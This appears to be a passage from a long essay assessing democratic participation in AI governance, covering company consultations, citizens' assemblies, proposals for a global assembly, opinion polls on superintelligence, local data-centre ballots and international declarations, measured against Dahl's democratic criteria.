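OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratically setting rules for AI systems. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the grants covered only how models behave, although OpenAI accepted that other matters, such as AI's economic effects, might also benefit from democratic oversight. A team could therefore use a grant to ask people how a chatbot should talk about vaccines, but not whether OpenAI should train a more powerful model.

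OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the winning teams learned. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose them from nearly 1,000 applicants. Many teams found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that participants recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. One team wrote chatbot guidelines that each had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccines.

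OpenAI also took part in a consultation more directly about risk. In June 2023 a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,000 Americans what they most wanted to ensure when it came to AI safety. They could rank other people's answers and add their own. The project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that the top answer was to avoid relying too much on systems that even researchers do not fully understand, and that worries about overbearing regulation came last. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them. This resembles the duty Dahl wanted to place on officials, but no one could enforce the company's promise.

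After the grants ended, OpenAI set up a team to build public input into its models. In 2025 the team recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and asked them to rank four possible answers to each of a set of prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were about politics, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

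OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI chose the prompts, recruited only people who could read English, and did not ask participants afterwards whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It also says OpenAI is less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence of public consent, because people were choosing among answers OpenAI had supplied, and the model doing the comparison had learned from human preference data.

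In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults voted on one another's suggestions using Polis, an online deliberation tool. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, offensive statements and ones they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so.

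To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and the researchers multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

Consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Statements needed a score of roughly 0.72 to get in. Suppose group A has 80 per cent of the participants and group B has the rest. If 86 per cent of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and gets in. If 95 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B agree with another statement, its overall support is also 86 per cent, but it scores only 0.48 and does not get in.

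This protects a minority from a large majority, but it departs somewhat from Dahl's criterion of voting equality. It also favours statements that hardly anyone disputes. It would probably exclude questions such as how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for medical progress, although these are the kind a society most needs to decide.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic later used one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. But the company's staff still led the writing of the longer constitution it published in January 2026. That document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists several Claude models as contributors and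 acknowledges outside reviewers.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay from the California Law Review, objects to company constitutions as such. It argues that a very thorough one can make questions, such as whether AI should pick bombing targets, look settled when the public should still be debating them. That warning seems fair, but a company that trains a model has to give it some rules, and published rules are easier to criticise than secret ones.

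Meta put more effort into deliberation. In October 2023, it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses Fishkin's method, to gather 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss what principles should guide how chatbots deal with users. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) reports their views before and after the discussion. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, promised another forum in more countries. Meta held it in October 2024 and lists 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They discussed how AI agents should interact with people and how much initiative agents should take in personalising what they offer.

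The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its grants, supports consultations of this kind but thinks the companies have failed to follow them up. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI's programme never came close to what the company's reach could support, and called Meta's forums "one-off pilots measuring sentiment". All three companies asked the public about a chatbot's manners and values, but none let the public decide whether to release a model or how dangerous a released model could be.

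### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Organisers outside the industry have been freer to let citizens choose the issues. In November 2025 the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. The centre wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 offered to give up four days, and 40 took part.

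The organisers used a weighted lottery to correct some of the bias this produced. People who placed themselves on the right of the political scale made up 11.2 per cent of everyone who answered but only 6.8 per cent of the volunteers, and the lottery raised their share to 8.1 per cent in the assembly. The lottery could not correct for people who never replied, and a panel of 40 also has the weaknesses of any small sample.

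Members of a citizens' assembly on AI spent the first day learning about the subject, then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they asked for a federal AI office, long-term research funding, help for people changing careers, and labels for work made by humans. Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", they also wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

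The members had more control of the agenda than participants in any of the company consultations, but they could only hope that politicians would adopt their proposals. The assembly was held at a research university and asked for more research funding. The venue may not have influenced this request, because 57 per cent of people in the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while 10 per cent trusted technology companies to do so.

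The local government of Snohomish County, Washington, wanted advice on how it should use AI. Forty randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 draft recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. In late 2024, an Irish jury of 24 people discussed AI in healthcare and called for strong legislation, as The Irish Times reported in *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Both panels dealt with the use of AI by public services, where a government already has authority. A county has no similar power over the AI models a company in San Francisco trains.

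National governments have been slower. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report. The committee was still recommending one in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a similar request to the Scottish and British governments.

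### Plans for a global assembly

Several groups want citizens to have a say in AI governance at the global level. A report by the campaign group Connected by Data, summarised by The Living Library, sets out five options, including an independent global assembly and a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports. Citizens' Track on AI, a related campaign, wants the United Nations to build citizen deliberation into its Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

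Landemore's plan has three stages. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do, and who should govern it. This could produce a draft global constitution within months. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could change or replace the draft. Landemore compares the result's legal force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

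The plan's main weakness is that it depends on the companies in the first stage. They would own the channel, the software that summarised the answers, and the list of users. Landemore acknowledges this, and cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Some of the models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. She suggests using several models that check one another and reporting results by region, and she thinks an imperfect draft would be better than none because later assemblies could correct it. But if money or interest ran out after the first stage, there would be no later assemblies to correct the companies' draft.

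A month later, Landemore (2026) proposed a more specific job for such an assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI progress to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang say neither company can simply slow down because each fears that the other will race ahead, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other.

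Landemore and Tang describe this as a "stag hunt", a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two companies, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down while the rival races is worth 0. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q* does better to slow down too if 4*q* is greater than 3, that is, if *q* is above 75 per cent. The companies can slow down without a world government forcing them to, but each needs good evidence about what the other is doing.

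Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could supply some of that evidence. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who work for the companies, and judge them by the companies' own risk thresholds, could not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly from around the world, independent of companies and governments, to help provide that assurance.

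Much depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If winning alone were worth 5, more than the 4 from a shared slowdown, a company would do better to race, whatever its rival did. Trust would then not be enough, and someone would have to punish companies that raced. President Trump seems to see the competition with China more this way, since he has resisted a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage. An assembly would also have to rely on expert inspectors to find out what was happening inside a data centre. It could give people more reason to trust their findings, particularly if it chose the inspectors and set the standard they applied, but members from authoritarian countries might not be free to speak their minds.

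### The call for a ban and what polls show

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably (Future of Life Institute). More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to AI Safety Newsletter. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows how far apart some of them are politically.

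The two conditions roughly match Dahl's distinction between instrumental and moral knowledge. Scientists would judge whether the technology was safe, and the public would judge whether it was worth having. The public could refuse a technology that every scientist considered safe, but it could not go ahead without the scientists' agreement unless it first changed the rule. The statement does not define "strong" or specify whether buy-in would mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or a good result in the polls. It also does not specify whether one country's public could consent for the others. A government that wanted to adopt the ban would have to settle these questions.

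The institute published a poll at the same time. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults, who first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the answers were:

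- 30 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed.
- 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe.
- 16 per cent would leave it to normal business processes or develop it as quickly as possible.
- The rest were ambivalent or unsure.

Future of Life Institute (2025) added the first two figures together and reported that 64 per cent opposed development until it is proven safe. That is accurate, but it combines two groups that want different things. If scientists announced that superintelligence was safe, only about half of the 64 per cent would drop their objection.

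Respondents did not want to make the decision alone. Asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, they ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies highest, ahead of technology companies. These answers show whom people would trust with delegated authority, which could give defenders of expert rule some comfort. They are not evidence that people would hand over the decision with no way of taking it back.

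Some respondents also gave inconsistent answers. Just over half of those who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, Frazier (2026) observes that polling gives only broad indications of what the public would think of a particular proposal.

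Later polls had similar results. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* in September was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

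These majorities have had little effect through elections so far. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party would manage it better. A voter who wants slower development therefore has no obvious party to choose. Voters must also weigh AI against every other issue in an election, as they did with the nuclear freeze in 1984.

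### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, some American voters decided directly on local ballot measures to restrict the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

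These votes gave residents a chance to stop a project, which no company consultation had offered. Local governments have long controlled land use, so campaigners did not need Congress or a new agency. As in Cambridge in 1976, people could block a laboratory or a building even though they had no authority over the technology.

But a vote on whether to build a data centre is a crude way to control what happens inside it. A company can build in another town, and a data centre used only to answer customers' questions looks much the same from outside as one used to train a dangerous new model. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence of how much AI risk people will accept. If enough towns refused, computing would become more expensive and AI progress might slow, so votes cast mainly over local concerns would have a large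 effect on the rest of the world.

### International declarations

Three international initiatives in 2026 dealt more directly with the risk, but gave citizens no part in the decision. On 16 July more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, diplomats and other prominent people signed the Rome Declaration, which called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI and the verifiable elimination of nuclear weapons. An opinion article on Common Dreams quotes the physician Ira Helfand, one of the conference's leading figures, summing up the shared danger as "Don't Let AI Get the Bomb." The signatories are much like the people Plato might have picked as guardians, but they used their reputations to persuade governments, as the Catholic bishops did in 1983, and claimed no power to decide.

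The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to The Next Web, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared warnings would still be useful, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed, but the companies helped make the promises and can mostly judge for themselves whether they are keeping them.

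Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The framework would include far more countries than the Paris Call. The nuclear ban treaty is a discouraging precedent, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Countries without frontier AI developers could write a similar treaty on AI, but it would restrain few of those developers unless the United States and China joined.

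### People without a seat

A country without a frontier developer bears some of the risk from AI and has almost no say in it, as foreign users of Fable 5 found in June. Consultations reach some of these people, but not on equal terms. A team from the Philippine news organisation Rappler, which had an OpenAI grant, found that speech-recognition software worked poorly in languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon, making participants' comments hard to transcribe. Landemore also expects people to differ in what they want. Many in Africa and India, for example, care more about economic development and national control of data than Western regulators do.

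A global assembly chosen by lot would represent the people of these countries better than diplomats at the United Nations, because diplomats represent governments, and some governments do not represent their people. If seats were proportional to population, an assembly of 1,000 people would have about one member from Switzerland and about 175 from India. This counts people equally, though small countries might reasonably ask for extra seats.

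Dahl's criterion of inclusion covers only adult residents, so it leaves out future generations, who cannot be consulted. Anyone who speaks for those generations will be in the position of a guardian, because they cannot remove their representative. The living have to decide anyway, but they could at least give extra weight to decisions that their successors can reverse. A later generation could lift a ban on superintelligence, but it could not recall an open model or undo an extinction. This argument favours caution but is not conclusive, because a delay might also lead to the deaths of people who are now ill, which would be irreversible too.

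### The proposals by Dahl's criteria

| Proposal | Who has a say | Who sets the agenda | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company consultations | Usually about 900 to 1,500 people | The company | The company decides what to adopt |
| Swiss assembly | 40 residents | The organisers chose the subject and members chose the issues | Advice to politicians and the public |
| Snohomish County assembly | 40 residents | The county | Advice to the county |
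| Data centre ballots | All local voters | Whoever can put a measure on the ballot | Limits on local construction |
| Statement on Superintelligence | The public and scientists, each with a veto | The signatories | Nothing until governments adopt it |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies | Governments and companies | Voluntary promises |
| Landemore's global plan | Chatbot users, then smaller groups and national and global assemblies | Probably the companies, then the assemblies | Moral pressure on governments |

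The data centre ballots do best on voting equality, because every local voter had one vote and the result counted, but less well on enlightened understanding. Meta's forums and the Swiss assembly do better there because participants had time to learn and talk, whereas OpenAI's participants in 2025 ranked their answers alone. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a scale for comparing such efforts, to keep companies from calling every survey democratic.

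Most of the proposals fall short on control of the agenda. A public that may discuss a chatbot's tone but not whether to release the model is in much the same position as Dahl's assembly with its committee of property holders. The Swiss members chose their own issues but had no power over any developer.

A duty for developers to explain their decisions would be easier to add. OpenAI partly did so in 2025 by publishing which kinds of changes it had rejected and why. A legislature could require such explanations from every large developer, much as California does for changes to safety frameworks. It could also require developers to reply in writing to an independently chosen citizens' panel before raising a risk threshold, though the developers would still make the decision.

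### Objections and replies

Critics worry that whoever organises a consultation will capture it. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lot, argues that random selection protects a panel from capture. It does protect the choice of members, but not the question, the briefing papers or the summary of the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both published the data from their consultations, which lets outsiders check the summary. Protecting the question and the briefing papers requires an organiser independent of the companies.

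A second worry is that consultation can be a substitute for control, where people give up their time and the organisers publish a report, but nothing changes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes warnings, based on experience in the Obama administration and Singapore, that online participation can attract many people but give them no real influence unless institutions commit to act. Companies could also cite a consultation when arguing against a law. The best safeguard is to decide, before the panel meets, who will respond to it and by when. Even a purely advisory panel can be worth having, for the reasons Lafont gives.

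Speed is a harder problem. The Swiss assembly needed a mailing, a survey and a lottery before its four days of discussion, while the US government withdrew and restored Fable 5 in less than three weeks. No assembly could have made those decisions in time, but one could have helped set the emergency rules beforehand and reviewed the officials' conduct afterwards. If opinions about AI change as quickly as OpenAI's grant teams found, new panels would also need to review these rules regularly.

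The last objection is that the public knows too little. In early trials, Anthropic's researchers got poor data from people who had never heard of generative AI, so they used screening questions to exclude them. The screening made the exercise work, but it resembles the voting exam that Brennan's argument would permit, and the people it excluded will also live with AI's effects. A panel that teaches its members first avoids this problem but costs more.

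Learning more about AI might not lead people to the answers that developers hope for. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among the quarter or so who scored highest, 79 per cent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who scored lowest. The lowest scorers were also the most inclined to leave the decision to the technology companies. The test partly measured awareness of AI's harmful abilities, such as deceiving people, so the high scorers may have been people who were already worried. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development.
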